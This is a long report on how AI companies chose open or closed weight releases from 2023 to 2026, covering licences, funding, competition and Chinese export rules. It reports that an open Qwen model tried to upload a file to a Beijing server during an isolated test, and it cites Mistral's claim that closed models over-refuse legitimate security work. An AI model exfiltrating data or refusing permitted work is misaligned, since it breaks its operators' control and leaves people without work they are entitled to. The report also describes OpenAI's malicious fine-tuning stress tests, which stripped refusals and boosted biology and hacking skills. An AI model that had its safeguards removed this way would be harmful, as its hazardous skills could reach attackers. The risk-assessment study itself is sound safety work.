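In September Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. Samsung led the round and a fund backed by the European Commission co-led it, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral titled its announcement *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. By "sovereign" it means AI that a country or company can run without depending on a foreign supplier. Openness had become part of what Mistral offered investors, so closing its best model would have hurt it more than in 2024.

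A month later, on 6 October, Mistral offered a preview of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, through its API. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* promised the weights by the end of the month. Until then, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test a version with fewer safeguards. On 9 October, Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) pointed out that the announcement used the term "open-weight" six times, while Mistral's technical documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon".

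Mistral kept its promise by publishing the weights on 29 October. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a licence that lets most companies run, change and share the model for free, and build it into products they sell. A company needs a separate licence for any commercial use if it, or an affiliate, sells "Model as a Service". Mistral defines this as giving outsiders access to a model through an API or hosted endpoint, with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. A cloud company that rents out the model therefore needs the separate licence whatever its size, while a software firm that adds a button for summarising contracts does not. The licence doesn't specify how freely customers must be able to write their own prompts before a product counts as such a service.

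This restriction protects a business Mistral had been building. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres and sells access to the model from them. Cornelißen reports that the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, so most customers will have to rent access. Under Apache 2.0, they could have rented it from any cloud company, and Mistral would have earned nothing from those rentals. In effect, organisations that can run the model themselves get the weights free, while Mistral keeps control of the rental market for everyone else.

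Mistral's market position also favours openness. On one widely used index of ability, Large 4 scores 26, compared with 32 for the best Chinese open models that Cornelißen lists and 59 for Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon. Few customers would pay to use a closed model that far behind. *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* gives Mistral's policy as "building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly". This is broader than the company's 2023 promise, but Mistral has not said which licence future models will carry.

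Safety affected the timing of the release more than its terms. Mistral acknowledged that Large 4 might make it easier to attack other people's systems and planned to strengthen its safeguards over the following months. It published the weights anyway, although it cannot update copies already downloaded. Mistral argues that defenders need such a model because closed ones often refuse legitimate security work. In its own tests, Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious requests, though further training can weaken this protection, as it can in Muse Spark Open.

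### Stability AI and Stable Diffusion

Stability AI, a London start-up, became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Academic researchers in Munich and the American company Runway had done much of the work, and Stability supplied computing power. Anyone could download the weights. The licence banned some uses, such as harming children, but let businesses use the model and sell the pictures without paying. Two months later Stability raised $101 million at a valuation of about $1 billion.

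Stability AI had less control over Stable Diffusion than its publicity suggested. In October 2022 Runway published version 1.5 itself. Stability asked Hugging Face to take it down, then withdrew the request. A Stability executive explained that the company had been delaying the release to reduce the risk of illegal and harmful images. The delay failed because any partner with the weights could release them.

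Stability found it hard to earn money from a product that people could legally use for free. Press reports put its expected 2023 computing costs at about $99 million and its revenue at about $11 million. In December 2023, Stability introduced a paid membership. Researchers and hobbyists could still use its newer models for free, while small businesses paid $20 a month and larger ones negotiated a price. Older versions of Stable Diffusion kept their original licences, so Stability could charge only for newer models that were good enough to make people switch.

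Stability AI sought more money and control with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, released on 12 June 2024, but the model disappointed users. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024) reported that the "Creator" licence cost $20 a month and excluded any company whose yearly revenue or outside investment had reached $1 million, or whose products had a million monthly users. The licence also limited how many pictures a customer could make. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, temporarily banned the model because it feared that Stability might gain power over anything users built with the model. Users also found that the model drew human bodies badly.

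On 5 July Stability AI replaced the terms, admitting in its *License Update* that the original licence had caused "confusion and concern". It removed the limit on pictures, promised never to ask legitimate users to delete their modified models, and made commercial use free for companies with revenue up to $1 million a year. It also dropped the limits on investment and users, so a start-up with $2 million from investors and no sales no longer needed the Enterprise licence required in June and could use the model for free.

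The dispute with users is the obvious reason for the change, and Stability acknowledged it. But the company's finances and leadership had also changed. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, left in March, and in late June it announced new investors and a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju. The new money made it easier to give up $240 a year from each small customer, and Stability kept its claim on larger companies, which could pay far more. It seems to have settled on this compromise. The European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion* lists Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from October 2024, as Stability's latest image model, under the same Community License.

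### xAI and Musk's promise to open older models

Elon Musk's company xAI offered its chatbot, Grok, to paying subscribers of X. On 29 February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, partly for abandoning openness, although Grok was itself closed. On 11 March he announced that xAI would open-source Grok that week, and on 17 March xAI published the weights of Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. It released only the base model, which had not been trained for conversation, and did not include the training data.

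Musk had an obvious reason to act then, because OpenAI could otherwise have pointed out that he didn't do what he was demanding of others. He also gave up little by opening the model. xAI had finished the model's initial training in October 2023, and on 28 March, eleven days after the release, it announced the stronger Grok-1.5 and kept it closed.

At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said that xAI would openly release each version once the next was fully out. He said that Grok 2 would follow when Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months.

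| Model | Launch | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Released in March 2024 under Apache 2.0 |
| Grok-1.5 | March 2024 | Kept closed when Grok-2 replaced it |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Released in August 2025 under xAI's own licence |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed at launch |

On 6 August 2025, the day after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Musk wrote that it was "high time" to open Grok 2 and that xAI would do so the following week. The weights appeared on 23 August, about a week late. By then Grok 4, which Björkegren classes as a closed release, had been out for more than a month. Grok 2's licence allowed commercial use but forbade people to use the model to train other AI models, except to modify Grok 2. Grok-1's licence, Apache 2.0, had no such restriction.

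Musk also promised that day to open Grok 3 in about six months. xAI appears to have missed that date, which fell in late February 2026. SpaceX had taken over xAI on 2 February. Musk's announcement of the takeover was mainly about building data centres in orbit and made no commitment on model weights. He had made his earlier promise in a livestream and in posts on X, without a published policy defining when a newer model is "fully out".

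### Did the licences follow the money?

All three companies changed their licences when their finances or market position changed, but new funding did not always have the same effect. Mistral opened its largest model three months after raising €1.7 billion, but put a new restriction on the next one about seven weeks after announcing that it had raised €3 billion. It had restricted Devstral 2 and Medium 3.5 before the €3 billion round. Stability charged for its models when it was short of money, then relaxed the terms within two weeks of announcing new investors. xAI went from an unrestricted licence to a restrictive one as it raised billions and its models improved.

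Each company's products at the time predict its release terms better. When Mistral mainly sold access to its best model, it kept that model closed. Once it also sold engineering and hosting, it could give away the weights, and it then restricted rival hosts. Stability had few other products, so it charged for the licence. xAI sells access to its newest Grok. It opened Grok-1 eleven days before announcing a stronger model, and opened Grok-2 only after launching two newer ones.

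The licence terms also show that safety had little to do with most of these changes, since limits on revenue, hosting or training rival models do little to stop criminals. Stability's delay of version 1.5 and Mistral's three weeks of testing are better evidence of concern about harm, because both companies postponed a release that would have brought them users. Both delays were short, and the public got the weights in each case.

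## Chinese developers' release choices, 2023 to 2026

While Meta and Mistral were restricting commercial use of their largest open models, Chinese developers took over much of the market for downloadable ones. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. According to Mozilla, seven of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 were Chinese models with open weights. The investment firm Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* put Chinese open-weight models at about 61 percent of all OpenRouter tokens in May. These figures leave out customers who buy directly from companies such as OpenAI, so the Chinese share of all AI use is lower.

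Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu all published model weights in 2023, but few people outside the industry noticed until DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

### DeepSeek's R1

Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund called High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in the city of Hangzhou in 2023 and paid for it with the fund's money. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1. It also published:

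- the weights of R1;
- the weights of R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by trial and error, without worked examples;
- six smaller models, which DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's outputs;
- a paper describing the training method.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed others to train their own models on its outputs. This made R1 more open than DeepSeek's earlier models, whose licence listed forbidden uses. But DeepSeek kept the training data and training code private, so R1 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Within days of the release, staff at Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild the missing parts.

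Liang had explained his policy in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He said that secrecy protects a company only briefly when technology changes fast, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that knew how to innovate. The company lost little by publishing, he said, and its engineers were proud when others followed their work. He described openness as more cultural than commercial, though he added that it attracted talent. He also said DeepSeek would not close its models later.

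This is good evidence of conviction, because Liang gave his reasons before DeepSeek was famous and the company kept acting on them when it had more to lose. In February 2025 it published much of the software it used to train and run its models efficiently, and it was still releasing its leading models' weights in 2026. However, DeepSeek had not needed to earn its own money because High-Flyer funded it. That may change, as DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026 (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026).

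On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 17 percent, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. Investors feared that cheap models would reduce demand for chips. Wing VC argues that investors misjudged who would be hurt, since Nvidia's value later rose to $5.14 trillion, while the companies that sell models lost market share to Chinese rivals. R1 also led OpenAI to reconsider its policy on open weights. In China, Tencent and Baidu added R1 to their search products within a month, although both had competing models.

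### Baidu's reversal

Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and kept the models behind it private. Its chief executive, Robin Li, became the best-known Chinese critic of open models. In an internal speech and at a conference in April 2024 he made three main arguments:

1. A company that sells access to a closed model can pay for computing power and staff. One that gives its model away has no such income.
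2. Outside programmers can improve open-source software by contributing code, but they can't easily improve a large model, because training is too expensive.
3. The owner of a large closed model can use it to make smaller ones, which will beat open models of the same size and cost less to run.

Li concluded that open models would fall further and further behind. In July 2024 he called them an "IQ tax", Chinese slang for something people buy only because they don't know better.

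DeepSeek's R1 undermined the conclusion by matching a leading closed model. It also weakened the second argument, since DeepSeek had improved Qwen and Llama models that other companies had given away. The first argument still held, because a hedge fund paid DeepSeek's costs.

On 13 February 2025 Baidu said that Ernie Bot would become free on 1 April. A day later it promised to open-source its next model series, Ernie 4.5, from 30 June. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, told investors the following week that the company had learned from DeepSeek that open-sourcing the best models could greatly help adoption, because people try such models out of curiosity. On 30 June Baidu released ten Ernie 4.5 models, ranging from 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with tools for training and running them.

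Competition explains this reversal better than the other usual causes. Baidu had fallen behind a free rival, and Li publicly admitted learning from it, an admission he had no obvious reason to invent. The government had already encouraged open source for years without changing his mind. Baidu still kept its reasoning model, Ernie X1, private, and in November 2025 it launched a larger flagship, Ernie 5.0, without publishing the weights.

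### Alibaba opens its best model, then closes the next

Alibaba had long published smaller Qwen models while keeping the "Max" models at the top of the family closed. Its record is therefore more mixed than its apparent move in the opposite direction, from open to closed, suggests.

| Max model | Launch | Weights of the Max model | Smaller models in the same generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed | Open, up to 72 billion parameters |
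| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | Open, up to 235 billion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | Open from 12 August | Alibaba announced plans to open a 27-billion model |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed | A 35-billion model open by 4 December |

Alibaba first published the weights of a Max model in August 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). The model, Qwen3.8, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. Even with each weight stored in four bits, it takes up about 1.2 terabytes, so most users would have to rent it from a cloud company. Alibaba's own cloud version added features for business use. The company said it wanted to reduce costs and remove barriers for developers, according to Zhang (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*.

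Three months later Alibaba returned to its old practice of keeping the weights of its Max models closed, and released Qwen4-Max without them. Qwen3.8-Max had been the only open Max model, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the new model with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba promised to publish small and mid-sized Qwen4 models one after another, according to the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, in *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. Within three weeks Alibaba published the 35-billion-parameter model, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as suitable for running locally.

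Alibaba's launch message for Qwen4-Max was about performance and cost, so its motive for closing the model has to be inferred. Safety is a poor explanation. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data that would have improved the model's hacking skills and added training to reduce chemical, biological and nuclear risks, both of which would have made an open release safer. Withholding Qwen4-Max also kept little new ability from attackers, because a rival open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1, scored 67.2 on a test of command-line tasks, compared with 48.5 for Qwen4-Max.

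Revenue is a better explanation for the closure. Alibaba charged foreign customers $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, and any cloud company with the weights could offer the model for less. Alibaba cut those prices by a quarter for Qwen4-Max, to $1.50 and $4.50, and no other host can offer that model at a lower price. Alibaba also said that the average cost of a task on its internal test had fallen from $4.43 to $1.67. If its own costs fell as much, it could make more from each customer at the lower price, as long as customers could not buy the model elsewhere.

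### Moonshot and Zhipu

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, at first kept the models behind its Kimi chatbot closed. In early 2024 its founder, Yang Zhilin, told a Chinese interviewer that a company with a leading model would probably be unwise to publish it, and that companies that were behind were more likely to do so. DeepSeek then drew attention away from Kimi. In July 2025 Moonshot published Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, under a nearly unrestricted licence. The only extra requirement was that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name.

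Yang's remark is consistent with the release of K2 but not with Moonshot's later plan to release Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026 the company announced this model, which had 3 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights twelve days later. By Yang's reasoning, Moonshot had cause to keep the model closed because, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's closed Muse Wonder on a widely used index of ability.

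Moonshot was also worried about misuse. It reduced the hacking data used in training before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This gives developers an alternative to withholding a model. Anyone with the weights can undo safety training cheaply, as happened with Llama 2, but teaching a model a skill it never learned well takes new data and more training. But defenders also lose a tool for finding flaws in their own software.

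The main Chinese promises with a date or a recent follow-up were kept, or nearly so:

| Model | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's Ernie 4.5 | From 30 June 2025 | Released on 30 June |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | By 27 July 2026 | Released on 27 July |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | The week after 3 August 2026 | Released on 12 August |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Available by 5 November |
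| Alibaba's smaller Qwen4 models | One after another, with no date | One available by 4 December 2026 |

(Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, gives the date for K3, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms the release of K3.1 Pro.)

When these companies promised to release a model's weights, the release was only days or months away, and the model was usually already finished. Such promises are much easier to keep than Elon Musk's promise to open each version of Grok once its successor was fully released.

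Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University and calls itself Z.ai abroad, made a looser commitment. It had published small models since 2023 while selling access to larger ones. In early 2025, as it raised money from investors including Hangzhou city funds, it declared a "year of open source". It kept this commitment by releasing a 32-billion-parameter model that April and its 355-billion-parameter flagship, GLM-4.5, in July, both under the MIT licence. Zhipu still publishes large models, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as downloadable in October 2026.

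### The gap between open and closed models

The prediction that followers open their models while leaders close them depends on the size of the gap between the two groups. In September 2026, Mozilla published two estimates of that gap, both about four months.

The first came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of ability. On 1 September the best open model was five points behind the best closed one. The gap had averaged eight points, which Epoch equated with about four months of progress. At that rate, five points would be about two and a half months, but the gap widens whenever a company releases a better closed model.

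Mozilla made the second estimate from METR's data on "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla found that open models reached a given horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so the closed leader could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model could (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If the closed leader's horizon was 12 hours, the best open model's was about 7 hours.

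Open models' horizons were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months. But Mozilla's calculation used a simplified version of METR's method, and small errors in either trend would change that estimate a lot.

An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Kimi K3 nearly matched OpenAI's Sol on one command-line test, scoring 88.3 to Sol's 88.8. On professional tasks graded by experts, Anthropic's Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time. The gap was wider still on a test of finding several facts in a very long document, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41 percent. Developers ran many of these tests on their own models. The comparisons also leave out any unreleased models that closed laboratories use internally.

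A four-month gap fits the competitive explanation fairly well. Open models are good enough to win users, but customers who need the best model still have a reason to pay an American company. A Chinese developer that kept its model closed would also have only a few months before a rival gave away something better. But the gap was just as short for Alibaba when it closed Qwen4-Max, so the gap alone cannot explain why some Chinese companies publish their best models and others don't.

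### Why give the weights away?

**Customers abroad.** Many foreign businesses hesitate to send their data to servers in China. In early 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, and Italy's data-protection authority blocked its app. A company that downloads the weights can use the model without sending its data to China, so publishing them lets developers reach customers that an API would not. Publishing the weights does not remove all suspicion. Stan reports that in October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment.

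Low prices also mean that trailing developers have less income to lose by releasing their models openly. According to Mozilla's figures, one open model scores two points below Fable 5 on a capability index and costs 30 percent as much.

American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and Chinese start-ups also have much less money than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it did not have enough computing power. Krywko argues in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that publishing the weights let Moonshot spread its model using other companies' machines.

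Suppose a developer can serve 100 customers and 250 want its model. If it publishes the weights and 120 go to other hosts, 130 customers remain for its 100 places, so it loses no sales. A developer with spare capacity would lose sales at once. However, a developer with a shortage could keep its model closed and raise the price until only 100 customers remained. Publishing gives up that extra income because other hosts can undercut the higher price. The shortage therefore reduces the income a developer loses by publishing, but the developer still needs some other benefit to make publishing worthwhile.

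The shortage also helps explain the differences between companies. Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses and can serve far more customers than Moonshot, so it loses more by letting others host its best model. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and one of China's most popular chatbots, had even more reason to keep customers to itself and kept its main models closed through 2025.

**Adoption and hiring.** Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads on Hugging Face in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly, but wide use of Qwen still supports Alibaba's cloud business. For start-ups, the benefit is often reputation. The interviewee in *Can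 open-source beat OpenAI?*, republished from the news outlet Rest of World, says that a new laboratory struggles to attract talented researchers until it has published good work.

Well-known laboratories need this less, and some have begun to look for income. The same interviewee says that MiniMax changed its licence so that people who make money from its model must pay, partly to stop cloud companies from profiting without contributing. Mozilla notes that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, the first such rise for an open model.

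In a July 2026 post on X that Krywko quotes, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI sells closed models and competes with Moonshot, so Ball has an interest in the question. But he raises a real problem if open developers cannot earn enough to pay for their next model. Moonshot and DeepSeek have so far relied heavily on investors or a wealthy owner, and it is too early to say whether hosting and licence fees can replace that money.

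### What Beijing has said and done

The Chinese government has encouraged open-source AI for years. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to a national AI plan from 2017, before large language models existed. In August 2025, another national plan encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and sharing.

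In the same speech, Xi called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control but has not decided how to balance them. Beijing could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's V4 and did not, so officials evidently considered the risks acceptable. Webster thinks they worry little about dissidents using open models, because the state already monitors the internet closely and the best models need very expensive machines. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is more likely to change the policy.

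That summer, the commerce ministry had already spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreigners' access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report relayed in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Reuters relied on three unnamed sources. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max the following month, so the talks had not produced a general ban.

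On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) required companies, from that day, to register before exporting any of them, and invited comments until 15 November. It exempted technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

The ministry explained the draft to the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws. Companies that want to open-source a restricted technology would get a licence almost automatically. Companies selling access to a restricted model through an API would not need a licence, because the technology stays in China.

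The draft therefore supports open releases in principle but makes selling API access slightly simpler than publishing weights. It would also give officials a chance to refuse. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. The account also said that the rules would ban exports of models trained on what China classifies as "core data".

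Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, after the announcement and while the public could still comment on the draft, so the draft did not force a company to keep its best model closed. Alibaba launched the closed Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after comments closed. It may have wanted to avoid trouble with the new rules, particularly after its talks with the ministry, but no public document links the two events.

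## OpenAI's return to open weights, 2025 to 2026

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, a user in a public Q&A on Reddit asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"*. He said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that "not everyone at openai shares this view" and it wasn't the company's highest priority.

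With those qualifications, Altman's statement was an opinion rather than an openness commitment. In the same session he predicted that OpenAI would keep producing better models but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", as quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman*. Kevin Weil, then chief product officer, raised the possibility of opening older models.

### The announcement and two delays

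OpenAI made a firm commitment on 31 March, when Altman announced that it would release an open-weight reasoning model in "the coming months". It would be the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 (Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*, 2025). Altman wrote that OpenAI had long considered the idea but that "other priorities took precedence" (TMTPOST's *Sam Altman Announces OpenAI's First Open-Weight AI Model in Years*, 2025). He also promised extra safety work because people would modify the model after its release (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*).

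OpenAI had planned to release the model by the end of June. Altman then moved the release to later in the summer, saying that the research team had made unexpected progress and that the result would be "very worth the wait" (The Decoder, *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*). On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again without setting a new date, saying OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). He said that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back" (quoted in Gizmodo).

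Outsiders cannot check the first explanation, which also served as advertising. The second explanation has better support, because OpenAI asked outside reviewers for safety recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it ran new tests that they recommended. It released the model 25 days after announcing the second delay.

### What OpenAI released and what it kept

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger one runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, which many personal computers have. OpenAI reported in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, one of its paid reasoning models, on the main reasoning tests.

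OpenAI revealed much more about gpt-oss than it had about GPT-4, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows.

| | GPT-4 (2023) | gpt-oss-120b (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Private | Free to download |
| Number of parameters | Not disclosed | 117 billion, of which 5.1 billion are used for each token |
| Architecture | A "Transformer-style model" | Number and width of layers, and most design choices |
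| Computing used in training | Not disclosed | 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors |
| Training data | Public and licensed data, with no list of sources | "Trillions of tokens" of mostly English text, with no list of sources |
| Training methods | Mostly not disclosed | An outline, without the training code |

OpenAI withheld the data and methods that a rival would need to repeat its work. gpt-oss therefore does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, although it has a standard open-source licence. Rowan Curran, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had predicted in April that the model would be more opaque than other open models. He was partly wrong, because Meta and Mistral also kept their training data private.

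The release cost OpenAI little compared with the $40 billion it had raised that spring. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, computing for the larger model's training run would have cost about $4.2 million, not counting staff and earlier experiments.

### Training the model to be dangerous

Developers usually test whether an open model refuses harmful requests. These tests show little about what an attacker could do with the model, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff acted as attackers before the release, using a method the paper calls malicious fine-tuning.

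They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss-120b further in three ways:

- **Refusals.** They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. Its general ability did not suffer.
- **Biology.** They trained it to search the web and to answer expert questions about laboratory work. Because it was weakest at finding mistakes in experimental procedures, they had o3, a stronger OpenAI model, insert errors into published procedures for it to find.
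- **Cybersecurity.** They gave it hacking tools and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to assess severe risks. In biology, a model has "High" capability if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had placed o3 below that level, so it used o3 as a reference point.

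The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It answered written questions well but fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. The hacking training barely helped. On professional-level challenges, any gain was within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

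OpenAI had also removed some hazardous biology from the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. The halving seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that reduction.

### Marginal risk as the ground for release

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss-120b on two findings. The model stayed below High capability even after malicious fine-tuning. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to it, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b would add little risk.

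OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for harmful uses but not the three Chinese models it used for comparison. The comparison is cautious because an attacker could improve those models too, so the true gap is probably smaller than the tests showed.

The baseline also changed while OpenAI was testing. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with a version of DeepSeek's R1. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with web access. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking, OpenAI added both to the comparison and found them competitive with its fine-tuned model on biology. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen, although the model itself was no safer. By this reasoning, each strong Chinese release made it easier for OpenAI to justify its own on safety grounds as well as commercial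 ones.

Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases in risk can add up, a problem OpenAI had already faced with GPT-2's successive versions. Suppose the best open model scores 80 on a danger scale where 100 is unacceptable. If four developers in turn each release a model that adds 5 points, the score reaches 100, though each developer could truthfully say that its model added little. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, but its argument about absolute risk depended on where it set the threshold for High capability.

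### What the outside reviewers said

Three outside parties (SecureBio, METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang) reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory procedures and a new test built from procedures that experts had never put online.

The review was narrower than readers of OpenAI's launch post might assume. METR (2025) wrote that it examined only the method and did not evaluate "the merits of releasing its weights". It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI made METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR said the removal did not change its conclusions.

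METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, its reasoning or how it had set them. This matters because o3 was already close to the High threshold. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, which asks a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. One reviewer had proposed dropping ProtocolQA because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, which was the cautious choice if failing a different test would not have been enough to rule out High capability, but outsiders cannot tell how much weight OpenAI gave it.

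The new test gives OpenAI's conclusion some independent support, because every model scored below the expert threshold on it too. The review also didn't consider attackers with more money than OpenAI had assumed. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the improved weights.

### Why OpenAI changed course

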